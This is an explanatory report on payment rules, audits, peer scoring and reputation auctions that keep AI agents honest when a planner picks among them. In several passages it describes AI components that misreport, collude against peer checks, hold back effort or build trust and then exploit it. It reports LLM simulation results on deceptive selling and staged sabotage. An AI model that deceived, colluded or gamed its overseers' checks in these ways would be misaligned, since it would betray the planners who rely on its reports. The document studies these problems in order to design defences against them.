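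The deduction may make the forecaster unwilling to give advice. If the rental were worth 2 instead of 0.05, an honest forecaster would owe the mayor more than 1 each time she rented the hall. If it expected her to rent the hall without its advice, it would do better to say nothing. To keep the forecaster, she might have to raise its pay by nearly the whole benefit. Boutilier concludes that a decision-maker should ask forecasters whose interests are small or close to its own, or whom it can compel to answer. A planner can usually compel a model it runs itself, but an outside vendor can refuse.

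Boutilier's model is easier in one respect, because the mayor sees whether it rained whichever venue she chose. In the repair example, the planner would still have to account for not seeing the other plan's result. It could combine the two remedies by dividing the score by the probability of choosing the plan it carried out and subtracting the component's benefit from that plan. Zhou and colleagues combined such a deduction with randomly sampled checks and tested the combination on language-model agents.

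### A component that only recommends

A planner that will not randomise may not need a forecast for every plan. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a planner that asks for one recommendation and a forecast of the result of following it. The planner always follows the recommendation, and pays according to the forecast and the actual result.

The best plan and its expected value are provably the only things that payment can give the component a positive reason to reveal. A reward for accuracy about anything else makes easily predicted plans more attractive to the component. Suppose the best plan leads to any of four results with equal probability, while a bad plan always leads to the same poor result. Under a version of the Brier score for several results, an honest forecast earns 1/4 on the best plan and 1 on the bad one, so the component recommends the bad one.

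This restriction makes no difference when a plan can only succeed or fail, because the expected value then determines the probability of success. It matters when more than two outcomes are possible. For example, one plan may always deliver work worth 50, while another delivers work worth 100 half the time and nothing otherwise. Both have an expected value of 50, and the component has no incentive to tell the planner which is which. A planner that wants to avoid the gamble has to include that preference in its measure of value before it asks, for instance by counting a total failure as a loss of 100.

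Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that every payment rule that works amounts to giving or selling the component shares in the result. Each share pays 1 per unit of value the planner obtains, so a component with a positive number of shares has the highest expected payout under the plan with the highest expected value. If the price rises with each share the component buys, it stops buying when the price of the next share reaches its forecast of what a share will pay, so the number it buys reveals that forecast.

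Othman and Sandholm's score, for example, results if a share pays 1 when the plan succeeds and its price rises steadily from zero, reaching 0.5 after one whole share. A component that recommends X with a forecast of p = 0.6 buys until the price is 0.6, which gives it 1.2 shares for a total of 0.36. It nets 0.84, or 2p − p², if X succeeds and loses 0.36, or p², if X fails. The prices must be the same for every plan, or the component would prefer plans with cheaper shares. In effect, Porter and colleagues' payment for results also sells the winner a share, namely the whole value of the job.

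The planner never has to carry out a plan that it expects to fail, but it gives up part of the job's value. It can give up less by offering smaller shares, but this also weakens the incentive, as with Nisan and Ronen's bonuses. In the repair example, recommending Y instead of X lowers the component's expected score from 0.36 to 0.01, so a private benefit of more than 0.35 on that scale would make it recommend Y. The shares, like Porter and colleagues' rule, also require a component that can bear a loss.

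Oesterheld and Conitzer find that, with several advisers, none may profit if the project goes badly. A trader who sells a stock short gains when its price falls, and an adviser in that position would gain from a bad recommendation. The planner also cannot pay advisers according to how far they change its mind, as a prediction market does, because two pieces of evidence that lead an adviser to expect the same value from the project must earn it the same amount, even if one changes the decision and the other is useless. The planner could instead set each adviser's number of shares in advance, according to how useful it expects that adviser's information to be.

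These limits apply when any adviser might have information that changes the decision. If a component's forecast cannot affect the choice, the planner can score it with an ordinary Brier score. For example, one component could recommend a plan in return for shares, and another could forecast the result after the planner has committed to that plan. The forecast would be honest and detailed, but it would come too late to help choose the plan.

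### Later ways around the missing result

*Beyond Self-Resolution* proposes scoring a recommendation against an outside fact that the planner will learn whether or not it follows the advice. In the mayor's case, that fact is the weather, from which the mayor can tell afterwards how well either venue would have worked. A forecaster that recommended the park could receive the value of a park ceremony in the actual weather, even if the mayor had rented the hall. The method needs neither randomness nor shares, but it works only when such a fact determines how each plan would have turned out. In the repair example, the fact might be the results of tests that the planner could run on both versions of the program.

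The paper also lists zero-sum scores, which Hudson proposed in 2024, among the known remedies. Two components forecast the same plans, and each receives its own score minus the other's. Suppose both believe the probability is 0.6 for X and 0.1 for Y. If one of them reports less than 0.6 for X and the planner chooses Y, both get the same score for forecasting Y at 0.1, so the difference is zero. If the planner chooses X anyway, the component that misreported loses about 0.30. A component therefore gains nothing by steering the planner towards a predictable plan, because its rival benefits just as much from the predictability.

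This argument relies on both components having the same beliefs. Two copies of one language model might well agree, but the difference between their scores would not reveal any mistakes they share. The components must also compete. Their scores always sum to zero, so a company that owned both would earn the same total whatever they reported, and even a small benefit from the planner choosing Y would be enough to make it misreport.

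## Checking a few claims, and checking claims against each other

Payment by results requires the planner to see how each job turned out. A planner that can look at only a few jobs can still deter misreports, as long as components can't predict which claims it will check.

### How large the penalty must be

Suppose a false claim gains a component 10, and the planner checks 5 percent of claims at random. A penalty of F costs a liar 0.05 × F on average, so lying stops being profitable once F reaches 200. In general:

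smallest sufficient penalty = gain from the lie ÷ probability of a check

The penalty includes everything a component loses when the planner catches it lying. If the planner takes back the 10, the additional fine only needs to be 190. *Optimal Fines and Auditing When Wealth is Costly to Observe* applies the same division to offenders who understate their wealth to avoid a fine. Their lie gains them the amount of that fine, so the best penalty for lying is the fine divided by the chance of an audit.

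If a component's possible losses are limited, the planner has to check more often. The lowest sufficient rate is the gain from a false claim divided by the largest possible penalty. If a false claim gains the component 10 and it can lose at most 50, the planner has to check 20 percent of claims. If the planner can only take back the 10, it has to check every claim. A finished model on the planner's own machines, with no deposit to forfeit, is close to this second case.

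The planner could instead reward claims that pass a check. If it checks 5 percent of claims, a reward of 200 gives an honest component 10 on average, which matches the gain from lying. Fines cost the planner nothing when everyone is honest, but this reward costs it an average of 10 per claim, including claims from components that don't get the job.

The arithmetic assumes that one check settles whether a claim was false, but one check can't settle that for a claimed probability. Suppose a component with a true success rate of 0.6 claims 0.9, and the planner treats any failure on a checked job as proof of a lie. The component fails only four times in ten, so the penalty has to rise to 500. An honest component with a true rate of 0.9 would then lose an average of 0.05 × 0.1 × 500 = 2.5 per claim through bad luck. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem in their sparse audits by applying a proper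 scoring rule to the sampled jobs.

The planner also has to keep checking after components stop lying. Once deterrence works, every check confirms an honest claim, so checking seems wasteful. But if components expect the planner to stop checking, they have a reason to lie again.

### When the penalty is smaller than the gain

Sometimes even checking every winner isn't enough. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, study a planner that learns the winner's true value after awarding the job but can take back only part of what the winner gained. A grant agency, for example, can bar a dishonest winner from future grants but may be unable to recover money already spent.

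If the planner picks the component with the highest claim, every component claims the maximum. A weak component has almost no chance of being picked with an accurate claim, and if it wins with an inflated one, it keeps some of the benefit. Once weak components inflate their claims, stronger ones have to do the same, and the planner ends up choosing at random.

The planner can encourage honest claims by reducing what a component gains from lying. If it can take back 60 percent of the benefit from a winner that lied, the liar keeps 40 percent. To remove the incentive to lie, an honest weak component must therefore have at least 40 percent of the strongest component's chance of being chosen. With few components, the best rule narrows the range of claims, for example by treating everything above 80 as 80 and everything below 30 as 30, and then picks the highest. With many, the planner asks each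 component only whether it is above a threshold. It shortlists all those that say yes and a random portion of those that say no, then picks the winner at random from the shortlist. Beyond a certain number, adding candidates doesn't benefit the planner.

*Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) reaches a similar compromise for a planner that divides a resource, such as computing time, among components and can audit only a fixed number of them. The best rule combines targeted random audits with deliberate departures from the ideal shares.

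### Checking only the claims that ask for more

A planner can also make fewer checks by choosing which claims to check. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) analyses a firm that knows its own profits and an investor who can learn them only by paying for an audit. Economists call this problem costly state verification.

Without an audit, the firm pays the investor a fixed sum, because if the payment depended on reported profit, the firm would report whatever profit led to the lowest payment. If profits are poor, it can ask for an audit and pay less, but it will do so only if the reduced payment plus the cost of the audit is less than the fixed sum. Townsend showed that the best contract of this type provides for an audit only when profits are low. An ordinary loan works this way, since the lender receives a fixed repayment and examines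 the books only if the firm goes bankrupt. Insurance with a deductible does too, since small losses never lead to a claim.

A planner could use the same structure for cost claims. It might offer a fixed price of 60 for a job and agree to reimburse a higher cost if the component pays 5 for an audit. A third party might do the audit by examining the component's token bill. A component whose cost is 90 would ask for the audit, but one whose cost is 62 would accept the 60, because paying 5 to recover 2 would lose money. The planner examines only claims above 65, and a component can't profit by inflating its costs. In return, the planner lets the component keep the difference whenever the job costs less than 60.

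Townsend also found that random audits can leave both sides better off than a contract that always audits low reports. He called this a major criticism of that contract.

### One favoured component

*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) considers a setting with no payments between the planner and the components. The planner has one job to give, and every component wants it. Before awarding the job, the planner can learn a component's exact value at a cost.

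The planner names one favoured component, sets a threshold, and subtracts the cost of checking from each component's claim. If the result is below the threshold for every component except the favoured one, the favoured component gets the job unchecked. Otherwise the planner checks the component with the highest result, which may be the favoured one. That component gets the job if its claim was true, and another component gets it if the claim was false.

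To choose the favourite, the planner calculates a number t* for each component from this equation:

average value = average of (the larger of the value and t*) − cost of a check

The planner favours the component with the highest t* minus checking cost, and uses that difference as the threshold. If each of A, B and C is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 100 to the planner, then each one's t* is √(200c), where c is the cost of checking it.

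| Component | Cost of a check | t* | t* minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| B | 8 | 40 | 32 |
| C | 4.5 | 30 | 25.5 |

The planner favours B, which is the most expensive to check, and sets the threshold at 32. If the best rival claim is worth 32 after its checking cost, the planner expects 50 whether it gives B the job unchecked or checks the better of B's claim and the rival's. The first row below uses the net values of A, B and C from the report's opening example.

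| True values of A, B and C | What the planner does | Value after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 25 | Gives B the job unchecked | 40 |
| 20, 40, 60 | Checks C and gives it the job | 55.5 |
| 20, 90, 60 | Checks B and gives it the job | 82 |
| 20, 10, 35 | Gives B the job unchecked | 10 |

C cannot gain by exaggerating, because it never gets the job without passing a check. B gets the job unchecked only when A's and C's claims both fall short, and B's own claim doesn't affect whether they do. Otherwise B must also pass a check to get the job. So no component loses by being honest, whatever the others' true values are.

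In the last row, the planner gives the job to B, which is worth only 10, although C would have been worth 30.5 after the cost of checking it. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that no other rule without payments does better on average. If each of the three checks cost 18, for example, this rule would bring the planner about 60.2 on average, compared with 57 for always checking the highest claim and 50 for choosing at random.

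A component is also more likely to be the favourite if its value tends to be high or varies little. A planner might therefore favour a component with a long, steady record over a promising new one. But the favourite may still get little work. In one of the paper's examples, the favoured agent wins only slightly more than 1 percent of the time.

The rule assumes that checks are perfect, but a short test gives only a rough estimate of a component's success rate. It also assumes that the components' values are independent, which is doubtful if they run on the same language model. And the planner needs to know how each component's value is distributed, which it won't for an unfamiliar component. Bayrak et al. (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, study the same problem without assuming that the planner knows these distributions.

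### Checks on totals

A planner that can't check any single claim may still be able to check the average. If its records show that a certain kind of job succeeds 40 percent of the time, it can reject a set of forecasts for those jobs that average 70 percent. But *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) shows that a report can match the known average and still be badly misleading.

In their example, a risky treatment works for 40 percent of patients. The designer of the system knows this figure, but not which patients will benefit. An AI receives an attribute that splits the patients into two groups, 40 and 60 percent of the total, and reports how often the treatment works in each. The designer treats any group with a reported success rate of at least one half. Each correct treatment is worth 1, each wrong one is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0.

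Suppose that the treatment in fact works for everyone in the smaller group and for nobody in the larger one.

| Report | Success rate in smaller group | Success rate in larger group | Overall | Payoff per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 0% | 40% | 40 |
| False | 0% | 67% | 40% | −60 |

Two thirds of 60 is 40, so the false report passes the check. The designer then treats all 60 patients in the larger group and none of the 40 who would benefit. If the designer had ignored the AI and treated nobody, the payoff would have been 0. Similarly, a component's forecasts for a planner's jobs could have the right average even if all its high forecasts were for jobs that fail.

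The designer can limit the damage by giving the AI less information. Suppose 25 percent of patients would benefit and the attribute singles out only 1 percent of patients. The AI can then cause wrong treatment for at most that 1 percent, because claiming that half of the other 99 percent would benefit would exceed the known total. This protection fails if 50 percent would benefit. The AI can report that nobody in the small group benefits, which pushes the reported rate for everyone else just above one half, and the designer treats 99 percent of the population.

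In a revised version of the paper, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) have the designer fix how many patients to treat and let the AI choose which ones. With 40 treatments per 100 patients, the worst outcome improves from −60 to −40, while the best remains 40. They prove that when this is the only limit on the AI, each extra unit of possible gain brings an extra unit of possible loss. A designer who gives the worst case more than half the weight should therefore ignore the AI.

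Restricting the AI's information can improve this trade-off. In one of the paper's examples, the treatment works for four patients in nine. The designer gives the AI information that could identify patients certain to benefit, but none that could identify patients with less than a one-in-three chance of benefiting. The designer also limits treatment to one sixth of patients. The payoff per 100 patients is then about 16.7 at best, when everyone treated benefits, and about −5.6 at worst, when a third of them do. The possible loss is now a third of the possible gain. However, the designer has to know how much the AI could learn from each piece of information, which may be hard to establish for free text or computer code.

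The worst cases assume an AI that knows everything relevant and wants the designer to fail. A component that only wants to be given work has no reason to seek out jobs that will go wrong, so the losses it causes should usually be smaller.

### Scoring one report against another

A planner that never sees outcomes can still compare components' answers with each other. In peer prediction, it asks several components the same question and rewards each according to how its answer relates to the others'.

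Simply paying for agreement can encourage lies. In an example adapted from Bergemann and colleagues, two agents review a change to a computer program. The change is equally likely to be sound or faulty. If it is sound, neither reviewer finds a fault. If it is faulty, exactly one does, with equal chances for each. A reviewer that finds a fault therefore knows that the other has found nothing. If the planner paid for agreement, that reviewer would do best to say it had found nothing too.

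The planner can instead treat each report as a forecast of the other reviewer's report. A reviewer that finds nothing should expect the other to find nothing with probability 2/3. A reviewer that finds a fault should be certain of it. Scoring these forecasts with a version of the Brier score gives:

| Reviewer's report | Score if the other reports no fault | Score if the other reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
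| No fault | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Fault | 1 | −1 |

If the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer that finds no fault earns 5/9 on average by saying so and 1/3 by inventing one. A reviewer that finds a fault earns 1 on average by reporting it and 7/9 by hiding it. Honesty earns 2/9 more in both cases, even though the planner never learns whether the change was sound.

Both reviewers would also like to see the change approved, while the planner wants to approve it only if neither finds a fault. Bergemann and colleagues subtract the known benefit of approval from the reward, as Boutilier did for the weather forecaster. A planner that did not make this deduction could instead multiply the scores until reviewers no longer benefited from lying. If hiding a fault gained a reviewer 1, multiplying by 4.5 would be enough. More generally, Bergemann and colleagues prove that a designer can obtain any behaviour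 the agents are capable of, as long as rewards have no upper limit, agents with different private information have different beliefs about one another, and the designer knows those beliefs.

*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) criticises most peer-prediction rules for relying on such prior knowledge. Its method learns over many rounds how agents' reports relate to one another, and lowers the payments as its estimates improve. It keeps agents honest with high probability, provided they care only about the current round's reward and don't coordinate their reports.

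A planner without prior knowledge also can't rule out relabelling. If every component reported "fault" for "no fault" and vice versa, their answers would match each other just as often. Han and colleagues show that such reports lose no information, so checking a few answers against the truth could be enough to reveal the swap.

### Collusion and shared mistakes

Peer prediction makes honesty an equilibrium, but there can be other equilibria. In the review example, one component could always report a fault and the other could never report one, with neither looking at the program. They would score 1 and 1/9, and neither could do better by changing only its own report. The planner would reject every change and learn nothing.

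The two components could also agree never to report a fault. Each would then score 7/9 every time, compared with an average of 2/3 if both were honest. Either one could break the agreement and score 1 by reporting a fault, so independent companies might find the agreement hard to maintain. A company that owned both components would have no reason to break it. Two copies of one model might also keep to it, if they tend to make the same choice in the same situation.

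Pushing components to agree may also fail to make them truthful. Bergemann and colleagues point out that a penalty for disagreement might only lead two agents to take the same fixed action. They give a more elaborate reward that works when the agents' biases are in opposite directions and the designer knows how they are related. The gap between the agents' actions then reveals both biases, and the reward cancels them. For example, if one agent wants to overspend by 0.2 and the other to underspend by 0.2, the designer can reduce both errors to 0.02 or less. But this reward doesn't cover components that share the same bias, and components competing for work usually all overstate what they can do.

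Shared training can mislead the planner even when every component is honest. If both reviewers learned from the same data and miss the same kind of fault, each truthfully reports that it found nothing. Their combined score is 14/9, higher than the 10/9 they would get if one of them had caught the fault. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot would only make the planner more confident in the wrong answer. The score can also reward judging by a superficial cue. If two components agree more often about whether code looks tidy than about whether it works, they may score higher by judging tidiness.

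Some evidence suggests that peer scoring can work on language models. According to Bergemann and colleagues, Qiu and others (2026) used a separate expert model to predict one model's answer from another's, and scored answers against those predictions. Training on answers ranked by these scores recovered most of the accuracy that a model had lost when trained to deceive. The method worked better when the models giving the answers were larger relative to the expert. This is encouraging for countering deception, but it doesn't show what happens when the models and the expert all make the same mistake.

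The planner needs evidence from outside the group to find shared mistakes, so it should save some of its audits for cases where the components agree. If 10 percent of the changes that both reviewers approve are faulty, a thorough check of 50 approved changes chosen at random has a 99.5 percent chance of finding at least one faulty change.

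## Learning from kept and broken promises

A planner that makes many decisions can compare what components promised with what they delivered, and rely less on those that fall short. The only penalty for a component is losing future work, so the planner doesn't have to impose fines. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) defines what such a planner should achieve and constructs one that achieves it.

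Their theory concerns any agent with limited computing power that makes a series of decisions. In each round the agent picks from a finite set of options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what reward the other options would have given. It takes advice from hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. For a planner, a hypothesis can be a component that recommends itself for a job and states how much value it will deliver. The agent also estimates the reward it is about to receive.

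### Two requirements

First, the agent must not overestimate its own rewards in the long run. Over T rounds, its average overestimation is:

(sum of the agent's estimates − sum of its actual rewards) ÷ T

As T grows without limit, this average must settle at or below zero. Single estimates may still be too high.

The second requirement protects hypotheses from unfair rejection. A hypothesis outpromises the agent in any round where its promise is higher than the agent's own estimate, and the agent thereby rejects it. The agent tests a hypothesis by choosing the option it recommends. The hypothesis's record is a running total over those tests:

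record = sum of (actual reward − promised reward)

The agent may reject a hypothesis infinitely often only if the hypothesis's record goes to minus infinity across the rounds in which the agent rejects it. One test can lower the record by at most 1, so the agent must keep testing any hypothesis it rejects infinitely often.

Either requirement is easy to meet alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, however badly it chooses, and one that always estimates 1 never rejects anything. Now suppose an agent meets both requirements, and one component always promises 0.7 and delivers it. The component's record never falls below zero, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. From some round onwards, the agent's estimate is at least 0.7. Since the agent can't overestimate in the long run, its long-run average reward must also be at least 0.7.

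### An auction between promises

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by giving each hypothesis (here, each component) an account that starts at zero. In every round, each component bids the reward it promises, or its balance if that is lower. The planner gives the job to the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward its work produced. Every component also receives a small allowance. The currency exists only in the planner's books, so the method works even for a model with no money to forfeit.

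Each component's allowances must add up to infinity, so that a bad start never shuts it out for good, and the average total paid per round must shrink to zero. In the paper's example, component number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n.

Balances never go below zero, so the components together can't lose more than the allowances they have received. The planner's total overestimation can't exceed that amount either, so its average overestimation shrinks to zero. A component that promises more than the planner estimates must have a balance smaller than its promise, which means it has lost nearly all its allowance. If this keeps happening, its losses grow without limit.

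For example, component J is first on the list, promises 0.9 and delivers 0.5. Component K is second and both promises and delivers 0.7. The first tie goes to J.

| Round | J's bid | K's bid | Winner | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | J | 0.5 |
| 2 to 7 | 0.90 | 0.25 rising to 0.61 | J | 0.5 each time |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.65 | J | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.63 | 0.68 | K | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.70 | J | 0.5 |
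| 11 | 0.60 | 0.70 | K | 0.7 |
| 12 | 0.69 | 0.70 | K | 0.7 |
| 13 | 0.77 | 0.70 | J | 0.5 |

J wins the early rounds because its allowance covers its broken promises. After that, it wins only when new allowance lifts its balance above 0.7, and each win drops the balance back towards 0.5. The allowance keeps shrinking, so the gaps between wins grow. J's next wins come in rounds 16, 20, 25 and 31, and eventually each comes about 22 percent later than the last. J gets 19 of the first 100 jobs and 31 of the first 1,000. After 1,000 jobs, J's record is −12.4, K's is 0, and the planner has averaged 0.694 per job.

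Oesterheld and colleagues show how a planner can go wrong if it ignores promises and simply favours whichever component's jobs have gone best. If it happens to test a good component on hard jobs and a poor one on easy jobs, the poor one will have the higher average. Assigning the tests at random would remove this bias. Promises remove it without randomness, because a component can promise 0.4 on a hard job and keep its record intact by delivering 0.4. This only helps if the component can tell which jobs are hard.

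### What the tests cost

The planner loses 0.2 on each job that goes to J instead of K, or 6.2 over the first 1,000 rounds. A smaller allowance would reduce this loss but delay the discovery of good components. Under the paper's example allowance, a component in tenth place that could deliver 0.9 would need about 10³⁰ rounds to save enough to outbid K. If the planner instead gave every component 1/√n in round n, the tenth could compete almost at once. But in the run with J and K, J would then get about 900 of the first 10,000 jobs instead of 42.

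The guarantee also doesn't cover any particular job. An agent could choose badly for its first million rounds and still meet both requirements, because they concern only the limit. Under the theory, the agent seeks the best reward in the present round, whatever that choice does to later rounds. Suppose each test job given to J has a 1 percent chance of destroying the only copy of a customer's data. After 31 tests, there is a 27 percent chance that the data is gone, and that chance approaches certainty as the tests continue.

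*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about learning agents in environments with traps, which are states the agent can't get back from. An agent that explores enough to become optimal in the long run eventually falls into one. This kind of optimality is also a weak standard, because it only requires the agent to do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. The planner has to exclude such dangers beforehand, as it does when it chooses plans at random.

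Work that takes several steps causes a different problem. A forum comment, *The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, points out that the auction covers only single decisions, and considers letting bidders buy contracts for later rewards. Suppose an action leads to a reward of 15 or 5, depending on a coin toss the next day. A sensible bidder would pay up to 10 for the contract. But if owners must sell to any higher bidder, a rival can wait for the toss and buy the contract for just over 10 only if the reward will be 15. The first bidder then expects only about 7.5 and may not bid enough for the best action to win. If owners can refuse to sell, a bidder that starts out rich can hold on to long contracts and keep better bidders out. The comment suggests some fixes but doesn't settle on one.

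### Components that hold back

A record of kept promises shows only what a component delivered, which may be less than it could have delivered. If J and K both promised and delivered 0.1, the planner would meet both requirements and never discover that K was capable of 0.7.

*Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows why components might do this. In its example, one contractor produces 1 per job and another produces 0.8, and each decides how much to pass on. The planner uses a standard learning rule that moves work towards whoever passes on more. If the contractors compete, the better one passes on slightly more than 0.8, gets nearly all the work and keeps about 0.2 per round. If neither passes on anything, the planner splits the work evenly and gets nothing, while the contractors average 0.5 and 0.4 per round, which is more than either would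 keep by competing.

Braverman and colleagues prove that every learning rule guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best single component, even in the worst case, allows an arrangement of this kind. Each contractor enforces it by threatening to pass on its full value if the other starts getting more work. The proof shows that such an arrangement exists and is nearly stable, but not that components would find it. Components with a common owner wouldn't have to search for it.

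Their remedy brings back claims and payments. The planner first asks each component for its average value and pays for the answer according to a proper scoring rule. It then gives all the work to the component with the highest value, on condition that the component passes on the second-highest value, here 0.8, in every round. If the component falls short once, it gets no more work. The planner gets about 0.8 per round, but it learns about the components only at the start, so the method fails if they change later.

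### Spending a good record

A component's reputation is what others expect of it based on its record. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied people whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only by their actions. They benefit from building a reputation by being useful, and at some point they may benefit from exploiting it.

*Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) summarises Kerr and Cohen's list of ways online sellers can cheat. A seller can be honest in small sales and then cheat in a very large one, which they call value imbalance. It can cheat just before leaving the market, or return under a new name after ruining its reputation. It can also exploit the delay before bad ratings appear, or the period when a market is new and nobody has ratings yet.

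Value imbalance, in which a component builds a good record on small jobs and then cheats on a large one, works best when every job counts equally towards reputation. A component that completes 50 jobs worth 1 each and then deliberately fails a job worth 100 has kept 98 percent of its promises. *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (2013) describes a system in which reputation falls further after cheating in a larger sale. But the penalty comes after the loss, and it deters only a component that still seeks work.

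The auction does somewhat better if the planner measures all jobs on one scale. Keeping a promise exactly adds nothing to a component's balance, so 50 small jobs done as promised don't help it win a large one. But a component can build up a balance by delivering more than it promised. If it promised 0.5 and delivered 0.7 on 150 jobs, its balance would grow by 30, enough to let it promise 0.9 and deliver 0.5 on another 75. The planner could cap balances, but it might then reject a component whose full record was good, which the second requirement forbids.

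Language models have shown some of these behaviours in simulations. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o agents played buyers and sellers. Selling a poor product as a good one earned 6, while honestly selling a good one earned 4. When only ratings restrained them, all the sellers expressed an intention in interviews to exploit the end of the game, 63 percent to return under a new identity, and 23 percent to use value imbalance. About 46 of 357 sales were deceptive. The sales figure is stronger evidence than the interviews, because the questions may have suggested some of the answers, but it comes from only five runs that varied widely.

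Lei and colleagues then let sellers back a claim with a stake of 8, which a buyer could win by paying 1 to challenge a false claim. Deceptive sales fell to 14 out of 462. Under pressure from a price war, however, sellers deceived buyers nearly as often with stakes (8.0 sales) as without them (9.8). The stakes also depend on a challenge that reliably reveals the product's quality, which amounts to an audit.

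Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, had GPT-5.1 agents play repeated games of Avalon, in which secret saboteurs try to get onto teams and make missions fail. Saboteurs let early missions succeed and sabotaged later ones in 9 of 12 games with medium or high reasoning effort, compared with 27 of 76 comparable games with low effort. Because sabotage was their assigned role, this is evidence that the agents can exploit trust, not that they are inclined to. In a separate series of 50 games, the two players with the best reputations joined teams 46 percent more often than the two with the worst. Roles were dealt at random each game, so a good reputation didn't justify the extra trust.

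### Stakes that grow with the record

A planner can limit the damage by starting a new component on small jobs and giving it larger ones as its record grows. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, model how fast the stakes can rise. In each round the planner sets the stakes, and the component either cooperates or betrays. Betrayal brings a one-time gain proportional to the stakes and ends the relationship.

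Suppose a component earns 1 per round by cooperating at full stakes and values each round's income at 90 percent of the previous round's. Cooperating forever is then worth 10. A component that could gain 8 by betraying at full stakes has no reason to betray, but one that could gain 12 will do so sooner or later. The planner would prefer the betrayal to happen while the stakes are small.

If the planner starts at a tenth of full stakes and moves to full stakes in the next round, the untrustworthy component will wait. Betraying now would gain it 1.2, while cooperating once and then betraying is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 12 = 10.9. It betrays at once only if:

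next stakes ≤ present stakes × (12 − 1) ÷ (0.9 × 12)

So the stakes can rise by only about 1.9 percent per round, and going from a tenth of full stakes to full stakes takes about 126 rounds. A component that could gain 20 by betraying is less willing to wait. If the planner needed to expose only that kind, it could raise the stakes by 5.6 percent per round and reach full stakes in about 43 rounds. Honest components have to go through the same slow increase, so both they and the planner lose out.

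Hua and Watson find that starting small makes cooperation possible whatever the mix of trustworthy and untrustworthy agents. They also cite laboratory experiments in which people who could choose the stakes started small and built up trust. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies a related model where the untrustworthy party receives advice instead of giving it. It finds that a larger possible conflict of interest calls for smaller initial stakes that then grow faster.

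This remedy assumes that the planner can divide its work into small and large jobs, recognises a betrayal immediately and never deals with the offending component again. The last condition fails if components can easily take new identities. Ending the relationship at the first failure would also soon eliminate an honest component that succeeds nine times in ten. Finally, the remedy assumes that the component's gain from betrayal stays the same over time, so a long record offers little protection if the provider replaces the model.

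### When the component changes

The auction responds quickly to some changes. Suppose that after 1,000 rounds K's provider swaps in a cheaper model that still promises 0.7 but delivers 0.4. K has saved about 1.9 by then and loses 0.3 on each job at first, so it wins five more jobs before J outbids it. A planner that compared average rewards would take much longer to switch to J, because K's 969 good jobs would keep its average above J's 0.5 for more than 1,900 further jobs.

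The planner takes longer to detect improvements. If J's provider had instead fixed J after round 1,000, so that it delivered the promised 0.9, the planner would not have tested J again until round 1,197. Until then, it would have given K 196 jobs that J could have done better, for a total loss of about 39. Starting a new account for each version would shorten the wait, but the planner can do that only if the provider discloses the change.

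## Experiments on whether AI agents can predict their own success and cost

Payments, tests and reputations can encourage a component to give honest estimates, but these help the planner little if they are wrong. Several research groups have measured the accuracy of AI agents' forecasts about themselves in settings where the agents had nothing to gain from a false forecast. The errors they found are therefore best read as honest ones, though they can still mislead a planner through the optimizer's curse.

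### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose components M and N are given the same 100 jobs, and each can do 40 of them. M forecasts a 0.8 chance of success on every job. N forecasts 0.9 on half the jobs and 0.7 on the rest.

| Component | Forecast | Jobs | Jobs it can do | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.8 | 100 | 40 | 0.4 |
| N | 0.9 | 50 | 35 | 0.7 |
| N | 0.7 | 50 | 5 | 0.1 |

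Both components forecast a 0.8 chance of success on average but succeed 40 percent of the time, so their calibration is equally bad. A planner with a record of past jobs can replace each forecast with the success rate that usually follows it, as in the last column. It can then use N's forecasts to decide which jobs to give N, but it still can't use M's to tell one job from another, because M has no discrimination.

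Researchers usually measure discrimination by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect foresight scores 1. M scores 0.5 and N scores 0.81, and rescaling their forecasts without changing their order changes neither score. So a planner that sees outcomes can correct the forecasts' calibration by rescaling them, but it can't improve their discrimination this way.

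### Forecasts before the work

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on Llama, GPT and Claude models. The first used 1,140 short Python problems. The prompt told the model not to solve the problem, warned that predicting success and then failing would be a very costly mistake, and asked for its chance of success as a percentage. The model attempted each problem separately from making its forecast. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning so that a model could not solve the problem before giving its forecast.

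Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. More capable Llama and GPT models were no better at forecasting than weaker ones. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and the ability to distinguish likely successes from likely failures seemed to improve too.

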